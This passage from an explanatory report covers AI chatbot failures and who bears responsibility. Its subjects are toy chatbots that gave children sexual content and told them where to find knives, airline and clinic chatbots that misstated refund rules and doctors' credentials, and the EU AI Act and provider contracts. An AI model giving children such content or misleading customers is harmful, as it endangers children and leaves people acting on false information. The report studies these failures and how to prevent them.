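PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit, as Combs (2025) reported in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*. The bear was back on sale by mid-December.

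PIRG also published a follow-up that December, in which it tested the Alilo Smart AI Bunny for the first time. NBC News ran its own test of five toys, including the bunny, and described it in *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Alilo told NBC that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

In 2026, PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, again gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to look for bleach, batteries and knives. A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs also gave sexually explicit answers, produced a ten-point list of places to find knives, and explained how to light a match.

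Both toys became less reliable as the conversations went on, the same pattern as in Kumma's 2025 test and in many of the experiments on long chats. If a toy responds safely early on but fails later, its maker is probably relying mostly on the model's own restraint, which the conversation history can weaken. A separate output filter that reads one answer at a time would give a sexually explicit answer the same score in the fiftieth minute as in the first. The pattern isn't conclusive evidence, because the questions may also have become subtler over time, and a filter can miss a subtle exchange at any point.

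### What changed inside Kumma

Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI has published the bear's system prompt or described its filters, before or after the repair.

| | Kumma in November 2025 | Kumma after the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o by default, with others available | GPT-5.1, according to FoloToy in early 2026 |
| System prompt and filters | Unpublished | Changed after an internal audit, details unpublished |
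| What FoloToy knew about the test | Nothing | PIRG's questions and many of the bear's answers |
| Result | Explicit in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate conversations |

The new model alone could account for much of the improvement. The gains OpenAI has reported for long conversations concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They don't establish that a newer model will also refuse to discuss sex with a child, but they probably extend beyond those topics.

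The bunny and the panda still failed in 2026, when toymakers could rent better models than in 2025. This is some evidence that a new model isn't enough to make a toy safe, but only if the two companies had switched to one, and it's unclear which models they used. In December 2025, OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo was using its API.

PIRG had also published its conversations with Kumma at length, so FoloToy could have blocked those specific subjects. Blocking them is worth doing because they're the subjects parents worry about most, but it would improve the bear's test result more than its overall safety. Other testers have found faults outside PIRG's list. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC got the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

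Chance also affects the test results. Murray and colleagues note that the toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and they present their results as a sample, but they don't give the number of conversations. Suppose the repaired bear still fails in one long conversation out of ten. A tester who holds five long conversations has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no failures, while a child who has one every day would see about three failures a month. A tester would need 29 long conversations in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten.

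A better experiment would separate the effect of the model from the effects of the prompt and filters. FoloToy could run its old prompt and filters on GPT-5.1, and its new ones on GPT-4o if it still has access, using the same script and at least 30 long conversations for each combination. If the old settings failed in 15 of 30 conversations on GPT-4o but only 2 of 30 on GPT-5.1, most of the improvement would be due to OpenAI's new model. A software tester could do all this by sending text to the model, without using the toy.

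Kumma's second result shows that a cheap toy running on a rented model can get through about an hour of hostile questions from adults, which the first test gave reason to doubt. It is still unknown which of FoloToy's changes other toymakers should copy.

### What OpenAI required, and what it checked

When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys in 2025, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require businesses that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing them to graphic self-harm or to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it gives businesses tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI requires companies that target children to obtain parental consent and to follow COPPA, the US children's privacy law, where it applies.

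Kumma seems to have broken the consent rule. The researchers could talk to the bear straight out of the box, and FoloToy never asked for a parent's permission. Any buyer could have found this out within minutes.

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it lets toymakers put them into products for much younger children. Perhaps it regards the toymaker or the parent as the user. Murray and colleagues asked why OpenAI allows others to build what it won't release itself, and its answer about usage policies doesn't really address the question.

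Google prohibits developers from using its models to build products for minors. PIRG nevertheless found at least five toys for sale online whose makers claimed to use Gemini, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Google has also published a case study about Miko, which seemed to PIRG to imply that Gemini helps provide the robot's safeguards.

In early 2026, PIRG tried signing up as a developer with AI model providers. Most asked only for an email address, a credit card and acceptance of their terms, and the researchers built chatbots for an imaginary teddy bear in 15 minutes, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. If FoloToy went through a similar process, OpenAI may not have known that its model was being used in a toy.

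OpenAI acted only after an outside test, probably in part because software that scans only the text of answers can't recognize this kind of violation. An explanation of a sexual practice may be acceptable for an adult but a clear violation for a five-year-old, so detecting the violation requires information about who is listening. PIRG knew the toy was meant for children because it had bought the product, a teddy bear. OpenAI could learn this by asking at sign-up, or from the system prompt sent with every request, if the prompt mentions a child.

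It is also unclear how FoloToy got back onto an OpenAI model. The PIRG report behind Futurism's article raises the possibility that FoloToy's claim to use GPT-5.1 is false. Futurism adds that the company could have opened a new account under another name or could be using one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models, in which case the bear isn't running GPT-5.1. OpenAI may also have lifted the suspension because of the repairs, which would be a good reason. The company has declined to clarify. Other toymakers therefore can't tell whether a suspended business has to prove anything before it returns, which weakens suspension as a deterrent.

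### Who should make the toy safe

Cross says AI companies let toymakers use their technology and "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". The sign-up test supports her claim that the third parties are unvetted. The rest is a little too strong, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, offers free moderation tools and cut off FoloToy within a day. OpenAI's defence is, in effect, that it sets rules and punishes violations. That works tolerably well for harms that a business can put right later, but less well for toys, because a parent can't undo a conversation that a three-year-old has already had with a bear.

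The toymaker is still the only party that can put most safety measures in place. It knows the age of its customers, writes the system prompt and decides how much of the conversation the model sees. It can also run a second check on every answer, and that check can be unusually strict in a toy. A filter that wrongly blocks one answer in ten would ruin a furniture shop's chatbot, but a toy can change the subject and few children will complain. The bigger risk of a strict filter is an over-cautious reply to a child who is trying to report that someone has hurt her. None of the three toys in the 2025 test could automatically alert a parent when a worrying subject came up.

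Providers could still test toys before granting access. Da Costa says PIRG had found more than 20 toys built on models from OpenAI or Google. At 29 one-hour conversations each, testing 20 toys would take 580 hours, or about 15 weeks of work for one person, which either company could easily afford. Murray and colleagues cite a count of over 1,500 AI toy companies in China. If all of them applied, testing one product from each would take 43,500 hours, so a provider would have to use simulated children for most of the conversations and people for the doubtful cases.

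### Shops and the State of California step in

Retailers withdrew toys faster than the providers changed their rules. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys that PIRG had flagged. Three days later, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Amazon first replied that it requires third-party sellers' products to comply with the law.

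By 2 December, Amazon was removing most of the toys, though AI companions for adults stayed on sale. The company now says that brands need its approval before selling AI toys and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo among the brands affected, based on information from the advocacy group Fairplay.

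Amazon removed Miko's and Curio's toys along with Alilo's, although Miko and Curio had shown the stronger safeguards in PIRG's first test. Amazon seems to have decided which toys to remove by whether it had approved the brand, and *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes the policy the same way. Amazon's approval could become the check before sale that the providers have lacked, but Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that it was unclear how the company would decide. It also won't cover toys sold elsewhere. eBay had not followed Amazon by 2 December, and in 2025 FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website.

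A California law will soon ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a blog post on toynews-online.biz and a weaker source, gives the start date as 1 January and describes the law as a pause on sales of chatbot toys for under-16s.

How the ban defines such a toy will matter a great deal. Daily Voice reports that many of the Amazon listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18. If the ban went by the stated age range, those sellers could claim to be exempt. A test of who is likely to play with the toy would be much harder to evade. A general ban would also make no exception for toys that have been repaired. FoloToy's Kumma bear and Alilo's bunny would both be off sale in California until the ban ended, despite FoloToy's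 work on the bear.

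## Air Canada's chatbot before a tribunal

Retailers and lawmakers can take an unsafe toy off sale, but that doesn't compensate people who have already lost money because of a chatbot's answer. In the best-known claim for such a loss, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in a dispute over two tickets.

### The answer and the page it linked to

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

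The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which correctly stated that the policy didn't apply to requests made after the customer had completed the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, and Moffatt filed a claim.

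### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal basis for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, a claim with five parts. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they rely on it.

| Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | Air Canada owed one because Moffatt was its customer |
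| An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| Negligence | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong |
| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions is Rivers's summary of what the airline was "in effect" arguing. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

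The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A link to the source may help a careful reader, but it did not protect Air Canada legally in this case.

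The tribunal found Air Canada negligent, but its decision describes no evidence about how the airline had tested or maintained the chatbot, so a company that could show careful testing might do better on this point. Claimants must also show that they reasonably relied on what the chatbot said, which protects businesses from pranks. The visitor who got the Chevrolet dealer's bot to offer a Tahoe for $1 would have struggled to show that he reasonably believed the offer.

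Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the tickets would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which is $1,640.36 together, but the decision uses $1,630.36. It also adds up the reduced price of the outbound flight as $474.23, when its own figures add up to $464.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

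### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal is an online body that decides certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its decision does not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers found that it hadn't proved a contractual defence. An airline that produced the relevant clause might have had a stronger case. The decision doesn't discuss whether the trip counted as complete when Moffatt applied, a day before the flight home.

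The decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved, though people often describe the case as an AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot may have been displaying a reply that an employee had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That reading makes the case more useful to customers, because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

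### What would have prevented the error

The topic limits, harm filters and turn caps in the earlier cases would not have prevented this error, because the question was on-topic, the answer was polite and the chat didn't need to be long. The right control depends on where the wrong rule came from, which nobody outside the airline knows.

| Possible source of the wrong rule | Control that would probably have prevented it |
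|---|---|
| A prewritten reply that was wrong or out of date | Making one person responsible for both the policy page and the reply |
| An old page in the chatbot's document store | Limiting retrieval to the current policy page |
| A language model's own wording | Showing the policy text itself, or checking each answer against it |

A second model checking the chatbot's answer against the right policy page could have found a plain contradiction, because the answer covered people who had already travelled, whom the page excluded. Showing customers the policy text is simpler, and it suits any question where they will spend money based on the answer.

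Testing would have helped in all three situations. An obvious test was to ask the chatbot whether a customer can claim a bereavement fare after the trip, and an employee comparing its answer with the policy page could have spotted the mismatch in a minute. The furniture shop could test its 20 most common questions about refunds, deadlines and delivery charges in the same way, and repeat the test whenever a policy changes.

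### A clinic's chatbot and two doctors

On 12 May 2026, a much higher court than the Air Canada tribunal decided a case that definitely involved an AI chatbot. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

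In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment, though neither man had completed specialist training. In two other answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

The clinic said an outside firm had built the bot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false claim about the two doctors. But the website had advertised other doctors' specialist titles, so the bot may have given the two doctors a colleague's title. If the clinic's account is right, vetted documents again failed to prevent a wrong answer.

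After a warning letter, the clinic switched the bot off and added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", German for a medical specialist, and a keyword filter that suppressed the word in answers. All three false answers had used the plural, "Fachärzte", which an exact match for the singular would miss, so the filter has to cover both forms. The filter may also stop the bot from correctly calling a colleague a specialist.

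The clinic argued that the bot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the answers. The judges said the repair proved that the clinic could control what the bot told patients. They treated the false answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, so it didn't matter whether the clinic had been careless. They added that the clinic would have lost even if carelessness had mattered, because patients would obviously ask about qualifications and the fix was easy to make before launch. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

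The repair didn't end the dispute, because the clinic refused to sign a declaration promising to pay a penalty for any repetition. It now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repeat. If the bot answered 2,000 questions a year about qualifications and the instruction alone failed once in 500 times, the bot would still give four false answers a year, which is a good reason to add the filter.

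The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026) still cited the judgment as a warning to insurance brokers.

### Other countries

Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, takes a similar position. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. This is guidance, not a court ruling, but the CMA can enforce consumer law. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before launch, have an experienced person review their conversations regularly,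 and correct prompts quickly. One of its examples is an agent that ignores a shop's extended returns policy.

There appeared to be no comparable ruling in the United States by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A 2025 California law, AB 316, already prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

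DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for what chatbots tell customers on a company's own website. That fits the main reasoning in Hamm better than the reasoning in Moffatt, where negligence was one of the five steps. Two cases are also little evidence of a trend. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still used Moffatt as its reference case in October 2026, although no South African court has to follow it.

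### Would a disclaimer have changed the result?

The Moffatt decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. With a warning, Air Canada could have answered Rivers's point that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Two cases against companies that run their own AI models show that warnings can matter.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons for the ruling, one of which was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Eric Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist had seen several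 disclaimers, knew that such models make things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Few airline customers have that much reason to doubt what a chatbot tells them.

In the second case, a Chinese AI app invented a university campus, then promised the user ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for ¥9,999, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final. According to Sixth Tone, the judges found that an AI can't make a binding promise by itself and that the developer hadn't authorized it to make one for the company. They also required proof of fault. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* concludes that clear warnings to users are essential to a provider's defence.

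The Hangzhou ruling offers a shop limited reassurance, because the app was answering a general question about a university its operator didn't run. A shop that sets up a bot to explain its own refund rules can less easily claim that it never authorized the bot to speak about refunds. In Moffatt, Rivers also awarded compensation for false information, so the outcome didn't depend on a binding promise.

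German judges have given less weight to what users supposedly know about AI. The clinic argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and that they check the answers. The court in Hamm found no basis for this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court was considering general knowledge about AI, not a prominent warning beside the answer.

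On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements about publishers in its AI search summaries (LG München I, 2026). The court rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* that a court in Aachen also barred Google in October from repeating false AI-generated claims about a senior doctor. In both cases the false claims harmed someone other than the reader, and a warning to readers does little to help a publisher they now believe is a fraud.

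A general notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes" probably wouldn't have protected Air Canada from liability. The airline offered the bot as a source of information about its fares, and a grieving customer booking a flight for the next day had little reason to treat a specific answer with a 90-day deadline as a guess. A notice next to the answer, telling customers to read the linked page before booking because only that page sets out the refund rules, would have been more likely to work. But an airline that can attach that notice to the right answers could show the rules there instead. A bot can also contradict its own warning, as New York's MyCity chatbot did when it said people could rely on it for professional business advice.

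### Recovering the loss from a supplier

None of these rulings decided whether a business that has to compensate a customer can recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot or the model. No supplier was a party in Moffatt. In Hamm, the clinic had to answer for the contractor's work on the bot, but the contractor wasn't a party either, so the court didn't need to divide the cost between them. OpenAI, Google and the Hangzhou developer were defending their own products.

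Suing a supplier over a loss the size of Moffatt's would cost far more than the business could recover. For a larger claim, the business would need evidence that the fault lay with the model and not with its own prompt, an outdated page or a missing check. Many chatbot plugins don't log the retrieved passages, so a shop using one might be unable to prove even that the model had received the correct policy. Its claim would also depend on the contract it accepted when it signed up.

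## How the EU AI Act and providers' terms divide the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the companies behind a chatbot, and a contract divides the risk between the business using the chatbot and the company that supplies its model. Both are in place well before a court has to decide who pays when the chatbot misleads someone. The Act came into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, and EU lawmakers changed some of the dates in July 2026.

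### Who counts as a provider

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the EU AI Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The AI industry usually uses "provider" more narrowly, for a company like OpenAI, and calls a furniture shop that builds on OpenAI's model the deployer.

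The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. The model that OpenAI offers through its API is a general-purpose model, because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into their products. The shop's chatbot, with its system prompt, document store and chat window, is an AI system. If the shop built the chatbot using the API and runs it under its own name, the shop is the system's provider. This is true even if the shop doesn't sell the chatbot, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The shop is also the system's deployer, since it uses the chatbot to serve its customers.

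| Company or person | Usual name in the industry | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, selling access to a model | Provider | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Shop that built its chatbot on the API | Deployer | Provider of an AI system, and its deployer |
| Maker of a chatbot plugin | Vendor | Provider of an AI system |
| Shop that installs the plugin | Deployer | Deployer |
| Customer asking about a table | User | None |

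A business that hires someone else to build its chatbot may still be the provider under the Act. The German clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles had an outside firm build the bot, but the clinic would probably be the provider if it offered the bot under its own name.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. For example, a plugin maker might get its model through Microsoft's cloud, while a freelance web designer writes the shop's system prompt. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds fine-tuners to the usual roles. These are companies that train an existing model further on their own examples. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance from July 2025 treats such a company as a model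 provider only in limited cases. The rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A furniture shop's fine-tuning would fall far below that, and writing a system prompt doesn't modify the model at all.

### What the shop owes its customers

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure that people know from the start of their first conversation that they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot needs no notice where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but that companies should read the exception narrowly. For example, a bot called Emma with a photo of a woman needs a notice. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so a British furniture shop that delivers to Dublin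 has to consider it.

The rule covers genuine two-way exchanges but not bots that only give automated responses. It therefore probably doesn't cover a menu with prewritten answers, although Air Canada's chatbot may have worked that way and still misled a customer.

As the provider of a system that generates text, the shop must also mark the output so that software can detect that it came from an AI. This duty will be much harder to carry out than the first. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The exceptions, which include one for standard editing help, don't obviously cover a chatbot that writes whole answers. One way to mark text is to build a statistical pattern into the model's choice of words, but this requires control over how the model generates text, which OpenAI has and the shop doesn't. The Commission's voluntary code on marking considers techniques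 that model providers can build in to help downstream businesses, but the legal duty stays with the system's provider.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office enforces these transparency duties only if one company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. It also supervises the makers of general-purpose models. If the shop's settings and OpenAI's model both contribute to a chatbot failure, a national authority deals with the shop and the AI Office deals with OpenAI.

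### What the model's provider owes the shop

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do and to comply with their own duties. The rule took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission (2025). OpenAI therefore has the extra time for GPT-4o, the model in the Kumma bear's first test, but not for GPT-5, which came out a few days after the rule took effect.

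This documentation describes the model in general. It may include a warning that the model sometimes attributes one product's features to another, but the shop has to measure for itself how often that happens with its own 400 assembly leaflets.

### High-risk uses and changes of purpose

The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A chatbot that answers questions about returns isn't high-risk, so a shop that merely installs one has very few duties under the Act.

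National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists two new bans among the other changes.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for businesses that build on a model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
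| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

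Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The furniture company would do this if Ruth, in its personnel department, set up a general office assistant to rank job applicants. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

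The assistant's original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Since the July amendments, this explicitly includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave Ruth's employer with the full set of duties and no right to the original provider's help.

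If the company instead builds its applicant-ranking tool directly on a rented model, a different paragraph requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier that sets out the information and technical access it needs to comply. That paragraph has no similar opt-out, and its exemption for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. A small company can't negotiate with OpenAI, however, so much depends on the standard contract. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract templates.

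### What the contracts demand

OpenAI's standard services agreement puts most of the responsibility on the business that holds the account. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI supplies the service largely "as is", and the business is "solely responsible" for how it uses the model's answers and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. The business is also responsible for everything people do through its application. OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, so a business should check these clauses against the version it accepts.

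The agreement also divides the cost of lawsuits. OpenAI promises to indemnify the customer, which means covering their costs and damages, if a third party claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. In return, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own application.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, limit the company's promise to cover claims over the model's answers. The promise doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant filter or safety feature, changed the answer, or combined it with other companies' products. Most chatbots combine the model with somebody else's software, so a business shouldn't count heavily on this protection.

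For other claims, each side's total liability is limited to what the business paid in the previous 12 months. The limit doesn't apply to indemnities. If the furniture shop pays OpenAI $50 a month, it can normally recover no more than $600 from OpenAI for a loss caused by bad answers. But if one of the shop's customers sues OpenAI over the chatbot, the shop's promise to cover that claim has no upper limit.

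These clauses bind whoever holds the account. When a plugin company holds it, the shop has to look at the plugin's terms instead.

#### Children and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI's services agreement requires parental consent for minors, and a business that breaks this requirement loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes clearer protections for children and teenagers, in force since 20 November, and clearer requirements for high-stakes uses. The *Usage policies* in force a year earlier banned automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including education, housing and employment.

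OpenAI also offers developers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers from things like graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens*, 2026). OpenAI presents them as a starting point and doesn't include all of its own internal safeguards. Because the policies are written for teenagers, a toymaker that used them would still have to work out what protections a four-year-old needs.

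Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, has similar rules. Products for minors need extra safeguards. When a consumer product gives advice or makes decisions in fields such as law, health or hiring, a qualified professional must review the output first, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. That review rule wouldn't cover Ruth's applicant rankings, because her tool is internal rather than a consumer product. OpenAI's ban on automating employment decisions without human review could cover them, if the November update kept it. The ban would then apply more than a year before the Act requires human oversight of such systems.

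#### How a business loses access

OpenAI can suspend a customer for breaking its agreement or policies, or when needed to stop a security emergency. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but it can act without notice when necessary. It also promises to work with the customer to restore access promptly after verifying that the customer has fixed the problem. If FoloToy had this agreement, OpenAI should have checked the repaired bear before lifting the suspension, though the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to publish what it checked. Either side can end the agreement if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of written notice.

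### Which behaviours a business can change

The provider's training also limits what a business can do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, it separates fixed rules from defaults that a business can override. A business may give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain subjects, or allow things that are off by default, such as violent scenes in a fiction-writing app. It can't override the rules against helping to make biological weapons or producing child sexual abuse material.

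The constitution also protects users from the business. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The furniture shop can restrict its bot to furniture, but it can't instruct the bot to tell a customer she has no right to return a table when the shop knows she does.

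These behaviours come from training, so they can fail, and they apply only to text the model processes. If the shop's topic filter blocks a customer's message, Claude can't reply with safety information. The shop also can't leave the Act's disclosure duty to the model, because the model should say it is an AI when someone asks, but the Act requires the customer to know from the start.

### A wardrobe in a child's bedroom

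Suppose the furniture shop built its chatbot on OpenAI's API. A customer in Cork asks whether she has to fix her new wardrobe to the wall of her son's bedroom. According to the wardrobe's leaflet, she must. But the chatbot's search returns a passage from the leaflet for a low cabinet, which can stand freely, and the passage doesn't name the product. The chatbot tells her she doesn't need to fix the wardrobe to the wall. Three weeks later, the wardrobe falls over and breaks the boy's arm.

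The shop could easily have prevented this by adding the product's name to every passage, or by showing the official leaflet whenever somebody asks about safety. An hour of test questions about wall fixings might have revealed the problem. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by training its model to check which product a passage refers to, but it couldn't have known that the shop's leaflets were badly labelled.

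The shop was also in the best position to detect the mistake, provided its log included the retrieved passage. OpenAI's servers processed the question, the passage and the answer, but OpenAI had no copy of the right leaflet. OpenAI could have noticed in its own tests that the model tends to misapply unlabelled passages, and could have warned businesses in its documentation.

The shop would most likely be liable to the family. The reasoning in Moffatt, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, supports this, although it wouldn't bind an Irish court. The AI Act would do little for the family, because it gives injured people no right to compensation and its accuracy requirements cover only high-risk systems. If the chatbot had told the customer it was an AI, the shop might not have broken the Act.

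A separate EU directive could matter more. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply product liability without proof of fault to software as well as physical goods. The family might then be able to claim against the maker of the chatbot, and possibly the maker of the model, if the software came onto the market after that date. Courts would have to decide whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot a defective product. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

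If the family sued OpenAI too, the shop would have to cover OpenAI's costs under the services agreement, because the claim relates to the shop's application. If the shop tried to recover €20,000 from OpenAI, the $600 limit would apply, and the shop would have to go to arbitration instead of court.

### Who should carry more of the duty

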